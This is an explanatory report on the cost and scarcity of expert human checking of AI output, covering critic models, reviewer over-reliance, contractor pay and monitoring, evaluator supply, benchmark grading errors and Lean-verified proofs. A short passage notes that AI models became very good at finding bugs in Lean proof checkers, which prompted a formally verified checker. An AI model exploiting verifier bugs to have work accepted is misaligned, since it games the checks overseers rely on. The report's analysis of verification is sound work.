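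An AI critic whose flags are usually wrong can still save money when flaws are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and the critic flags six of them along with 200 sound ones. Experts would need 33 hours to verify the 206 flags, at a cost of about $4,400. If they instead checked all 1,000 outputs for an hour each, they would find about four of the 10 flaws, at a cost of $135,000.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a comparable choice for US food benefits. If an ordinary review succeeded 80% of the time, reviewing only the riskiest categories cost a median of 2.8 times as much as combining such reviews with AI flags. The simulation allowed five minutes for every flag, including false ones.

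These savings assume that the expert judges every flag correctly. In the 206-flag example, an expert would reject about 33 false flags for every real one, and might well stop reading them carefully. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described this from experience: "you get flooded with false positives, and then you miss the real issues".

### Relying too much on the assistant

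An expert can also trust an assistant too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that people given a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would make their review pointless. Jain and colleagues measured this by giving different groups of crowdworkers different parts of the AI system's output on the uncertain sentences.

Without help, the raters were right 67.3% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 73.3%. Other forms of help, including the system's reasoning and verdicts, brought no significant improvement. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict did much better when the system was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Evidence alone helped when the system was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Paying a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on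 the system.

The benefit disappeared as the raters gained practice. In a later round, unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy on the uncertain sentences. Specialists are probably more like the practised raters, so they may gain less from an assistant than the early results suggest.

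*EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts would catch errors planted in an AI judge's output on teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They caught 51% of the false positives but 40% of the false negatives, another sign that omissions are harder to notice. They revised 21% of ratings where the output was wrong and 17% where it was right, so the errors had little effect on how often they made changes.

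*Counting the Bandages* (2026) measures the time lost when a reviewer trusts an assistant too much. A reviewer that overrated the writer of a draft spent 21 fewer minutes checking each draft but missed an extra 0.225 defects per draft. At 600 minutes to repair each defect, that added 135 minutes of work later. Checking less would have saved time overall only if a defect took less than about 95 minutes to repair. The reviewer was an AI model with the times for checking and repair written into its instructions, so the numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't show how people behave.

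### Whether help shortens the check

Trials in software companies have had mixed results on whether AI makes reviews faster. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled experiment with more than 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut average review time by 23%. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) found that reviews at Meta took 5.5% longer when reviewers could see code changes an AI system had suggested in response to their comments. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the suggestions as well as the original code. When Meta showed the suggestions to the code's author and collapsed them for the reviewer, the extra time disappeared.

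In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of an AI tool's comments as resolved, and most noticed a minor improvement in the code. But proposed changes took longer to close, as *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) points out, so even a correct comment can take more time than it is worth.

Suppose an expert has an hour for one output, needs 20 minutes to read it, and receives four comments from an AI critic, which is about CriticGPT's average. At nine and a half minutes each, going through the comments takes 38 minutes, which leaves two minutes for the expert's own search. On the illustrative curve, the expert would find about 2% of flaws in two minutes, compared with 29% in the 40 minutes available without the comments. The critic therefore has to catch more than about 28% of flaws to make up for the lost search time. A critic that caught 60% would easily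 do so, but the models tested on SPOT would not.

The nine and a half minutes probably include some time reading the papers, so judging a comment on a shorter output might take only five. The expert could then spend 20 minutes reading, 20 searching and 20 on the comments. If the critic caught 60% of flaws and the expert judged every comment correctly, the two would catch about 67% in the hour, more than twice as many as the expert would catch alone in the same time.

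Experts may also rely less on an AI critic's comments if they search for problems themselves before reading them. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. The expert's search could concentrate on what the answer leaves out, such as a deadline or a patient's kidney disease, since critics are most likely to miss omissions.

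## Why a paid hour is not always an hour of checking

At $135 an hour, $1 million buys about 7,400 hours of expert time. Experts spend some of those hours learning the instructions, doing work that quality control rejects, and reviewing each other's work. An hour of checking that ends up in the training data therefore costs more than $135.

### The price of a usable hour

A usable hour is an expert hour whose work passes quality control and enters the training data. Suppose each hour of work needs r hours of review at the same price P, and quality control accepts a share a of the work. Then

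price of a usable hour = P(1 + r) / a

If reviewers spend 18 minutes on each hour of work (r = 0.3) and accept 70% of it (a = 0.7), the price is

$135 × 1.3 / 0.7 ≈ $251

The $1 million then buys about 4,000 usable hours. In the earlier example of a $100 million budget, the average check would shrink from 111 minutes to about an hour.

The formula fits contracts that a vendor bills by the hour. A vendor that sells finished tasks has to recover the cost of rejected work through the price of each task. The vendor's share of the $135 may also cover some of the review, in which case the $251 includes the cost of that review twice.

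Vendors rarely publish r or a, but some of the projects described earlier give an idea of the range. OpenAI had a more experienced person review 14% of the median contractor's tasks, while half of all tasks on Reboot's mathematics platform were reviews. Shah and colleagues accepted only 54% of their clinicians' rubrics. An AI grader tested the rubrics, so this took almost no review time, but the rejections alone would raise the price of an hour of accepted work from $135 to $250. The true loss was probably smaller, since a clinician can reuse parts of a rejected rubric.

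| Review per hour of work | Share accepted | Price of a usable hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | $135 |
| 8 minutes | 90% | $170 |
| None | 54% | $250 |
| 18 minutes | 70% | $251 |
| 18 minutes | 54% | $325 |
| 1 hour | 54% | $500 |

The cheapest row describes a laboratory that accepts everything without review. A high acceptance rate can mean that the experts are good or that the reviewers are lax, and readers can't tell which from the price.

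Acceptance can also fall because the models improve. Josh Dzieza's article in The Verge describes a linguist who had to write questions that the client's model would get wrong, with a rubric for each. The linguist used to submit three or four a week, but by late 2025 managed one at best. If the weekly hours stayed the same, each accepted rubric took at least three times as much expert time as before.

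### Training people for projects that end early

Experts have to learn a project's rules before their work is useful. The television writer who expected 20 hours a week for two months would have worked about 160 hours. Four hours of paid training would have raised the price of a usable hour only from $251 to $257. But the project closed after about 20 hours, so the same training would leave only 16 hours for the work itself and raise the price to $313.

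Laboratories sometimes cancel projects because their data needs change. According to Dzieza, a laboratory that finds its model weak at chemistry will buy a batch of chemistry data and pause the work while it tests the effect. It may then want a different kind of data, or none. The vendor keeps more people on call than it needs because contractors cost it nothing while they wait.

A Communications Workers of America survey of US data workers found that 87% were regularly assigned tasks for which they were not adequately trained. The union has an interest in showing bad conditions, and its respondents were not mainly physicians and lawyers. But even an expert physician can misapply a rubric format that nobody has explained.

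### When two experts disagree

If two qualified people mark the same answer differently, someone has to spend more time finding out why. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses physicians' grades of HealthBench answers. Two physicians usually graded each case, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time.

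Suppose that every case has a right answer and that each physician gets it wrong with probability e, independently of the other. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability

2e(1 − e)

If independent errors accounted for all of the 22.5% disagreement between two physicians, each would have to be wrong about 13% of the time. But some of the disagreement could come from questions on which competent physicians legitimately differ.

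Borgohain and Mariathas could partly separate the two explanations because other physicians had labelled many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they involved.

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases with disagreement |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Physicians disagreed roughly twice as often when the question was unclear or lacked information, but no more often when the medicine was uncertain. A laboratory might therefore reduce disagreement cheaply by having the question's writer add details such as the patient's other medicines or kidney function before anyone grades an answer.

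This would solve only part of the problem, because the labels explained 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Replacing unusually strict or lenient graders would help even less. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlying physicians, disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently, which could not be measured because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

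Researchers who re-examine disagreements often find plain mistakes. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people marked phrases in chatbots' answers, and many disagreements happened because one person had missed a phrase that they later agreed should have been marked. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases where a model's label differed from the human one. The annotators were wrong in 13 of GPT-4o's 31 supposed errors and 10 of o3-mini's 35. Both projects involved labelling text, which is simpler than judging a treatment plan.

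Some disagreements remain even after every expert has looked carefully. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats experts' disagreement on subjective questions as something researchers should study, and cites earlier work showing that a majority vote can erase real differences between annotators.

A laboratory can distinguish mistakes from legitimate differences of judgment by showing each expert the other's reasons. If one expert withdraws, the disagreement was probably a mistake. If both stand by their views, the rubric should probably accept either answer. If the exchange takes each expert 15 minutes and happens on 22.5% of items, it adds just under seven minutes of expert time per item on average, or about $15. That is cheap compared with paying a third expert to check every item.

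### Contractors who let a model do the work

Vendors forbid contractors to use AI because their customers are paying for human judgement. One researcher asked Barber and Denain, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?"

The measured rates of AI use come from crowdwork. Researchers at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that 33% to 46% of 44 gig workers used AI when asked to summarise medical papers, according to Outsource Accelerator. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on the research recruitment site Prolific admitted using AI for open-ended questions.

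Velutharambath and colleagues also surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed such use. The most common clues were an AI-like style and unusually fast work, and a contractor can hide both. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

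Specialists may behave differently. They earn more and have more to lose, but their tasks take hours, which makes using AI more tempting. If models did 34% of the work that passed quality control, an hour of human work would cost $251 / 0.66, or about $380. If a laboratory paid two people to check each item, and each used AI independently at that rate, only 44% of items would get two human checks.

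An expert can check more thoroughly with a good AI critic. The harm comes from hiding its use, because the laboratory believes it has bought a person's independent opinion when it may have bought the output of a model much like the one that wrote the answer. If two checkers paste the answer into the same chatbot and it misses a flaw, their agreement will look like evidence that the answer is sound.

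### Who is behind the account

The same researcher also asked Barber and Denain how a company can make sure its contractors are "actually verified". Vendors don't publish how many applicants invent a degree or let someone else use their account. A background check can confirm that a chemist with a given name exists, but not that this chemist is the person doing the work.

A test of knowledge would be better evidence, but it takes time. Suppose a vendor gives applicants 20 questions like those in GPQA, on which specialists scored 65% and skilled outsiders 34%, and requires at least ten correct answers to pass. About 95% of specialists would pass, but so would about 10% of the outsiders. At half an hour per question, the test takes ten hours and costs $1,350 per applicant at the hourly rate the laboratory pays. A laboratory could justify this for someone who will work for a year, but hardly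 for someone joining a project that may close in two weeks.

### Pay and time limits

Paying per task rewards speed. At $90 per task, a checker who takes half an hour instead of an hour earns $180 an hour, but finds 24% of flaws instead of 38% on the illustrative catch-rate curve. Even if reviewers rejected a tenth of the rushed work and didn't pay for it, the faster checker would still earn $162 an hour.

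Hourly pay removes this incentive, but vendors then limit the time per task. Human Resources Director's *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job* (2026) recounts The Guardian's reporting on people who rated the output of Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One rater's limit for reading, fact-checking and rating about 500 words fell from 30 minutes to 15. Reading takes about two minutes, which leaves 28 minutes for checking under the old limit and 13 under the new one. The illustrative checker would catch 22% of flaws in 28 minutes and 12% in 13. Results from radiologists who read scans at twice their normal speed suggest the effect on real specialists can be as large.

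Experts with advanced degrees describe the same pressure. Amanda Brown, a biology professor who worked through Mercor and Handshake, found that the hours grew and the deadlines tightened, according to *Human Resources Director*. Katya's third project required her to find questions the model got wrong as well as write the rubrics, in the same time as before and for $8 an hour less. Dzieza writes that nearly every Mercor worker he spoke to had seen demands rise while time limits and pay fell.

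Contracts create some of the pressure to hurry. A vendor quotes the laboratory a price, the laboratory changes its instructions, and each task then takes longer than the vendor expected. According to Dzieza, the vendor responds by cutting pay or making people work faster. If a laboratory asks for a more demanding rubric without paying more, the rubric may therefore be written more hastily.

Time limits also encourage people to use AI. A retail expert told Dzieza that her target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot to help her write a question they couldn't answer. She then had another chatbot make the text sound more human.

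Software called Insightful records what contractors do on their computers. Companies say they need it to count hours accurately and prevent cheating. If contractors stop typing for a few minutes, the software prompts them to confirm they are working, and the company can deduct time that the software classes as unproductive. Typing is a poor measure of checking, because an expert who spends 20 minutes reading a paper to test one claim hardly types.

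Chris, a television writer, told Dzieza that colleagues who admitted going over the target time were sometimes gone the next day. He began switching off the time tracker Insightful while he read instructions, and kept working unpaid when a task ran over. His employer got more checking than it paid for, but its records would show him finishing within the target time. If it uses those records to set the next target, an expert unwilling to work for free will have to check less.

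Mercor's best-known pay cut affected contractors who labelled Instagram videos, which is easier work than specialist checking, so it is weak evidence of how carefully specialists check. *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) reports that Mercor ended the project, called Musen, in November 2025 and offered its contractors similar work at $16 an hour instead of $21. Mercor said some details of the reporting were inaccurate, without specifying which, and emphasised that the work is temporary and project-based, according to Briefly's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. Mercor also removed the help channels and team leads, according to Dzieza, which is more relevant here because it left people with nobody to ask about the instructions.

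All of these accounts come from people who chose to speak to journalists, and none of them measured how many flaws the pressure caused.

### What the lawsuits are about

Most of the lawsuits concern employment status. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) reports a claim that Surge deliberately treated employees as independent contractors to save money. Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. Mercor was sued in May 2026 on behalf of more than 30,000 workers (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). It asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

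Clarkson Law Firm's suits against Scale and Surge allege that both companies failed to pay for training time. This is the allegation most relevant to quality, because people who aren't paid to read the instructions have a reason to skim them. Employment status doesn't directly affect how well someone checks an answer, but if courts decided that contractors were employees, vendors would have to pay for benefits and overtime, and the price of an hour would probably rise.

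At least seven other suits followed a data breach at Mercor, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*. They mainly concern privacy, but the plaintiffs also allege that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. If that is true, some laboratories may already have the records to compare how long experts spent on an item with how many flaws they missed.

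### Remedies and their cost in hours

Epoch AI's interviews suggest that organising the work is harder than recruiting for it. Barber and Denain spoke to nine people and received written answers from nine others. One founder said that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality is. Another said the company's earnings were limited only by how many tasks it could produce at the required quality. A researcher said it is hard to find people to oversee the contractors.

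These are opinions from people in the business, without rejection rates or review times to support them. "Experts" is also a broad word. A founder who can easily hire a hundred programmers might struggle to find three specialists in a rare disease.

A blind solve by a second expert is a demanding check, but it takes as long as the work itself, which is 404 minutes for an average GDPval task. If a laboratory uses blind solves only for tasks on which the model never succeeds, and these are a tenth of all tasks, the average time across all tasks falls to about 40 minutes.

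Laboratories can also plant errors in the work to see who finds them. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, the test takes up about 5% of checking time, plus the time needed to write the errors. Estimating a 38% catch rate to within ten percentage points takes about 90 planted errors. An expert who does ten one-hour checks a week would need more than three years to see that many, while a team of 50 would need less than four weeks. Planted errors are therefore much better for measuring a team than for judging one member. They can also expose hidden use of AI if the laboratory plants errors that current models miss, such as omissions.

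A small permanent team reduces several of these losses. Its members learn the rules once, and reviewers learn whose work needs attention. Suppose this lowers review to six minutes per hour of work and raises acceptance to 90%. A usable hour then costs $135 × 1.1 / 0.9 = $165 instead of $251. The laboratory could leave the team idle for a third of its paid hours and still pay no more per usable hour than before. However, people who work together for years may develop the same blind spots.

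A founder told Barber and Denain that there had recently been "substantially more in-housing" at labs. Hiring experts directly avoids the vendor's margin and keeps training plans confidential. But benefits and taxes add 40% to a $90 wage, bringing the cost to $126, only $9 less than the vendor's price. Most of the gain would therefore have to come from better work.

Vendors are still better at supplying many people quickly. As one founder put it, "they have the guys". They can also recruit for work that would never justify a permanent job. *Human Resources Director* mentions a listing for a physician with experience of Rwanda's primary care system. A laboratory that needs such a physician for one week will have to train them, check their credentials, and pay another expert to review their work.

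## How many qualified evaluators there are

A vendor can probably recruit a thousand American physicians more easily than one physician who knows Rwanda's primary care system. The supply of checking for a particular kind of output is

hours per week = N × q × w × h

where N is the number of people in the field, q is the share of them qualified to judge this output, w is the share of those who are willing at the offered rate, and h is the hours each of them gives per week. A higher rate can raise w and h within days. N and q depend on how many people have trained in the field and what they have worked on since, so money changes them slowly.

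### Broad and narrow pools

The United States has about a million practising physicians and 1.3 million lawyers, and its universities award about 58,000 research doctorates a year across all subjects. The table compares the physicians with a hypothetical research subfield of 300 people, using guesses for the shares and hours.

| Pool | People | Qualified | Willing | Hours each | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
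| Physicians judging a common drug question | 1,000,000 | 50% | 5% | 5 | 125,000 |
| Specialists judging work in their subfield | 300 | 100% | 10% | 5 | 150 |
| Specialists judging one technique in it | 300 | 10% | 10% | 5 | 15 |

In the earlier example of a $100 million budget, a laboratory could buy 185,000 hours of physicians' time for checking. The 25,000 willing physicians in the table could supply those hours in a week and a half. Even if the guesses are ten times too high, the work would take only 15 weeks, so a laboratory is unlikely to run out of physicians for ordinary medical questions.

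The subfield's 150 hours a week would cover much less work. If two experts spend 111 minutes each on a task, they can check about 40 tasks a week, and a set of 1,000 would take almost six months. If grading one attempt to reproduce a research paper takes 42 hours, the specialists could grade three or four attempts a week. All their time for a year would cost about $1.05 million at $135 an hour, which a large laboratory could easily afford. If five laboratories split the time of the same 30 willing people equally, each laboratory would get 30 hours a week.

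Even within a field, only a small share of people may be able to judge a given output. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from theoretical physicists for *TheoPhysEval*, and they doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. One problem concerns a model of how information escapes from a black hole. A co-author of the paper it builds on needed about a day to adapt the original calculation. The team estimates that before modern AI agents, only a small number of experts had both the physics and the numerical skills to solve it, and that they would have needed several days.

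A doctorate in the right subject may not be enough to qualify someone as an evaluator. *Expert Data as the Bottleneck in AI Training*, from the vendor AfterQuery, describes a test of practical laboratory knowledge in which virologists with doctorates averaged about 22% on questions from their own sub-specialties.

A strong university department can also run short of suitable people. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a team based mainly at Yale audited six physics benchmarks and matched each problem to someone in its subfield. The paper lists 39 auditors, but the team examined only 56 of the 70 problems in CritPt, a benchmark of advanced physics, because it lacked the people and expertise for the other 14.

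Mercor reports a network of five million people, of whom roughly 30,000, or 0.6%, work through it in a given week. Scale claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, according to 科技迷M. These totals are a poor guide to how many people could check a particular answer. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* uses a government list of 923 occupations. If the 30,000 active workers were spread evenly across that list, there would be about 33 per occupation, before any division into specialties.

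The map also suggests that AI developers have concentrated on occupations with large total wages. Mercor found that a sample of 29 benchmarks covered five of seven legal occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor sells evaluations and calls the results provisional, and the sample leaves out many benchmarks. But if the pattern is real, there are many narrow pools of experts that no laboratory has yet tried to hire from.

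### What higher pay can change

At current rates, vendors seem to have more general workers than they can use. 科技迷M reports that on one of Katya's projects at Mercor, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers dropped what they were doing to claim them. When the tasks ran out, workers asked the managers for more hours. A weak job market adds to the supply. In August 2025, Handshake found that job listings on its site had fallen by more than 16% in a year, while applications per listing had risen by 26%. The 0.6% of Mercor's network that works in a given week is therefore a poor estimate of the share willing to work.

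Specialists with good jobs probably respond differently. A vendor could measure this by offering comparable specialists different rates and counting how many accept. To see why the answer matters, suppose the subfield's hours depend on the price P according to

hours per week = 150 × (P / $135)^ε

where ε is the elasticity of supply, roughly the percentage by which hours rise when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 1, a laboratory that wants 600 hours must pay $540 an hour. Its weekly bill rises from about $20,000 to $324,000, because the people who would have worked for $135 now receive the higher rate too. If ε is 0.5, the same 600 hours cost $2,160 each, or almost $1.3 million a week.

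The formula must eventually fail, since 300 people working full-time supply only 12,000 hours a week. The subfield's research would suffer long before demand reached that limit, because most of the extra hours would come from time the specialists would otherwise spend on their own work.

Training more people takes years. An American physician, for example, usually spends at least eleven years in education and training after secondary school. If 15 people join the subfield each year and ten leave, it grows by less than 2% a year, while DePue's forecast implies that spending on data will grow by nearly 100% a year.

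A high rate also attracts people who aren't qualified. Suppose 30 specialists and 300 outsiders apply, and the vendor uses the 20-question test described earlier, which 95% of specialists and 10% of outsiders pass. About 28 specialists and 30 outsiders would pass, so more than half of those hired would be outsiders. The rarer the specialty, the more strictly a vendor has to screen applicants, and it may need some of the same specialists to do the screening.

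### Human checking in an economic model

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) bases a theory of the whole economy on this scarcity. In this theory, the cost of having AI do a task falls quickly as computing improves, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. AI therefore produces more and more work that people can't afford to verify.

Catalini and colleagues ask how much a company would choose to spend on verification. With simplified notation, it picks the level of verification B that minimises

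C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L

where C(B) is the cost of verification, L is the amount of AI work the company deploys, and s(B) is the share it can verify. τ measures how well the AI's behaviour matches what people want, from 0 to 1, and ℓ is what the company pays when unverified work goes wrong. Companies verify more when they deploy more AI or face greater liability, and less when their AI is better behaved. If ℓ is zero, the second term disappears and the company verifies as little as it can.

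A shortage of qualified evaluators may not raise their pay, because a laboratory that bears little of the harm from bad legal advice may skip the check instead of bidding for attorneys. We therefore can't use the $400 that somebody offered attorneys for certain hours in October to estimate how many useful checks nobody paid for.

The model also predicts that the supply of checkers will shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, and if AI does that work, fewer juniors will learn enough to check it later. Physics is an early example. Some problems in TheoPhysEval would have made good first research projects until recently, but Chandra and colleagues now consider them unsuitable unless the student understands that the aim is practice. If the invented subfield gained five people a year instead of 15 while ten continued to leave, it would shrink from 300 people to 250 in a decade.

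When experts check AI output, they also turn their knowledge into training data, which helps automate their own work. The effect on the shortage is unclear, because a model that has learned an expert's judgement may need less checking by that expert. However, Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI verifier built like the AI it checks will tend to share its errors. They suggest that simulated practice could replace the lost junior work. The theory explains why a shortage could develop, but it can't predict how many physicians a laboratory will be able to hire next year.

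### When the model is better than the checker

Leading models now match or exceed the experts who write some of the questions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval when it had internet access. The physicists had first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found subtle errors in their own solutions. With the solutions corrected, all of those answers were right.

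Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They examined 152 apparent model failures on three benchmarks drawn from public sources, and only four were real errors by the model. The rest came from faulty questions, faulty reference solutions, or graders that marked correct answers wrong because they were in a different form. One grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference solution expressed the same quantity as √6P/18. An attentive student could have corrected that, but other flaws needed specialists. Condensed-matter experts had written a benchmark of 50 questions, and the auditors had to repair 29 of them and discard another.

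Mistakes like these become more important as models improve. Suppose that 10% of reference solutions are wrong, that the model's errors are independent of them, and that two wrong answers never match. If the model is wrong half the time, its answer differs from the reference on 55% of questions. It is right in only 5 of those 55 points, or 9% of the disagreements. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, they disagree on 11.8% of questions, and the model is right in

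(0.98 × 0.10) / 0.118 ≈ 83%

of those. A laboratory that trained this model against the reference solutions would usually be penalising correct answers when it marked them wrong.

These audits also looked mainly at answers that had been marked wrong. The physicists re-examined Astra's apparent failures. On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that every attempt had failed. If a model's answer and the reference solution contain the same error, the grader marks the answer correct, so a review of failures would miss the error.

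Checking a model's work can cost far more than producing it. Astra cost an average of $2.33 per problem. An expert who solved a typical problem independently in an eight-hour day would cost a laboratory $1,080, more than 460 times as much. Specialists in neighbouring areas would take much longer.

However, a checker doesn't always have to solve the problem. Someone who couldn't solve an equation can often substitute a proposed solution back in and see whether it works. A model's answer can also draw attention to a human mistake, as it did in TheoPhysEval. But checking is no longer easier than solving when it means reconstructing the whole argument and asking whether it started from the right assumptions. *PHYRD* (2026) notes that in theoretical physics, matching numbers don't prove that a derivation is valid. In its experiments, tools substantially reduced models' calculation errors, but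 conceptual errors remained about as common.

### Measuring models on longer tasks

The evaluation organisation METR faces the same scarcity when it measures AI progress. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

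Someone has to do a task to establish how long it takes. Three human attempts at each of 100 tasks lasting 27 hours would require 8,100 hours and cost $1.1 million at $135 an hour. If horizons kept doubling at that pace, a similar study a year later would need about ten times the hours and money. There are enough software engineers to supply those hours, but the invented subfield would need ten years to do so.

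METR has had to rely on little human data for some tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, notes that METR bases a task's length on successful human attempts, sometimes only a few, and estimates it where nobody succeeded. Allowing for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the evidence for rapid progress is much stronger than the evidence for any particular horizon.

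High reliability is even harder to measure. METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a time horizon at 99% success would require many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes reliable human timings harder to get. Laboratories that want to use a model in a hospital would care about something closer to the 99% horizon than to the length of task the model finishes half the time.

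METR's new tests also include work that requires judgement, which its own staff had to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results cover a few kinds of task, but they are a reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon in programming can replace the people who judge open-ended work.

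### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, computers can already do much of the checking. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs, and a program checks every step.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof contained 17 million lines of Lean. Reading one line every ten seconds would take a person about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 working years, and they would understand very little at that speed. Computers finished most of the checking the same day. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records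 that all 175,187 parts compiled without errors and that one independent checker accepted the full proof in under 28 minutes.

The next day Lean's users certified the proof as correct. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed: the formal statement expresses the hypothesis, the code compiles, the theorem the code proves is that statement, and the proof is valid. Computers did almost all of the checking for the last three.

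People still had to build trustworthy checkers. In 2026, AI models became very good at finding bugs in the programs that check Lean proofs, according to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026). Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and the community used it on the Riemann proof. Writing the checker required rare expertise, but it can be reused for later proofs.

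The formal statement also needed experts. For the Riemann hypothesis, it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists in Lean and number theory had examined it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) shows how easily a statement can go wrong. A short piece of code compiles and appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the coded statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the two sides are equal when a, b and c are all zero.

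A competent reader would notice a mistake in a two-line formal statement, but other statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. At a minute per line, someone who knows both Lean and these groups would need 93 hours to check them. As of 12 November, Xena's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups carefully, and considered the successful proof by far the best evidence that the statement was right.

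Sometimes a computer-checked proof establishes a different claim from the one readers care about. In October, OpenAI published Lean code with 290 of its mathematical results, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

Formal proof still greatly reduces the expert hours a laboratory has to pay for, because once an expert has confirmed a statement, a computer can check the model's proof on every rollout.

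Medicine and law allow much less automatic checking. A program could warn that nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for someone with advanced kidney disease, if someone had written the rule and the patient's record was complete. It couldn't prove that treating a particular patient's infection now is better than waiting for another test. In law, a program can confirm that a cited case exists and that a quotation matches it, but no formal test establishes that a judge should find the argument persuasive. Real outcomes could eventually provide a check, but a court case may take years, and a patient can recover after bad advice.

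Qualified evaluators can be scarce even in programming. AfterQuery reports that METR showed software maintainers AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The people best qualified to judge changes to a program are its maintainers, and there may be fewer than ten of them.

### Skills that carry over to other fields

If skills transfer between fields, as Greenblatt argued, a lab may not need many checkers in medicine or law. It could teach models careful reasoning mostly through mathematics and programming, where checking is cheap. Kinniment and colleagues found that models kept improving on tasks that are hard to grade.

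The evidence is mixed on whether gains from training in one field carry over to others. AfterQuery points out that DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, was not much better than its predecessor at software engineering. DeepSeek explained that it had applied little of this training to software tasks. AfterQuery sells expert data, and the example dates from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models. But it shows that a large gain in one checkable field doesn't guarantee a similar gain even in a closely related one.

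A laboratory that relies on transfer, training a model on proofs in the hope that its legal work improves, still needs lawyers to check the legal work. This would take them far fewer hours than writing all the training tasks. The audit calculated earlier for a flaw in 1% of outputs requires about 800 one-hour checks. It is easy to staff with general lawyers, but in the 300-person subfield it would take all the available hours for more than five weeks.

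### Work that needs judgement more than rare expertise

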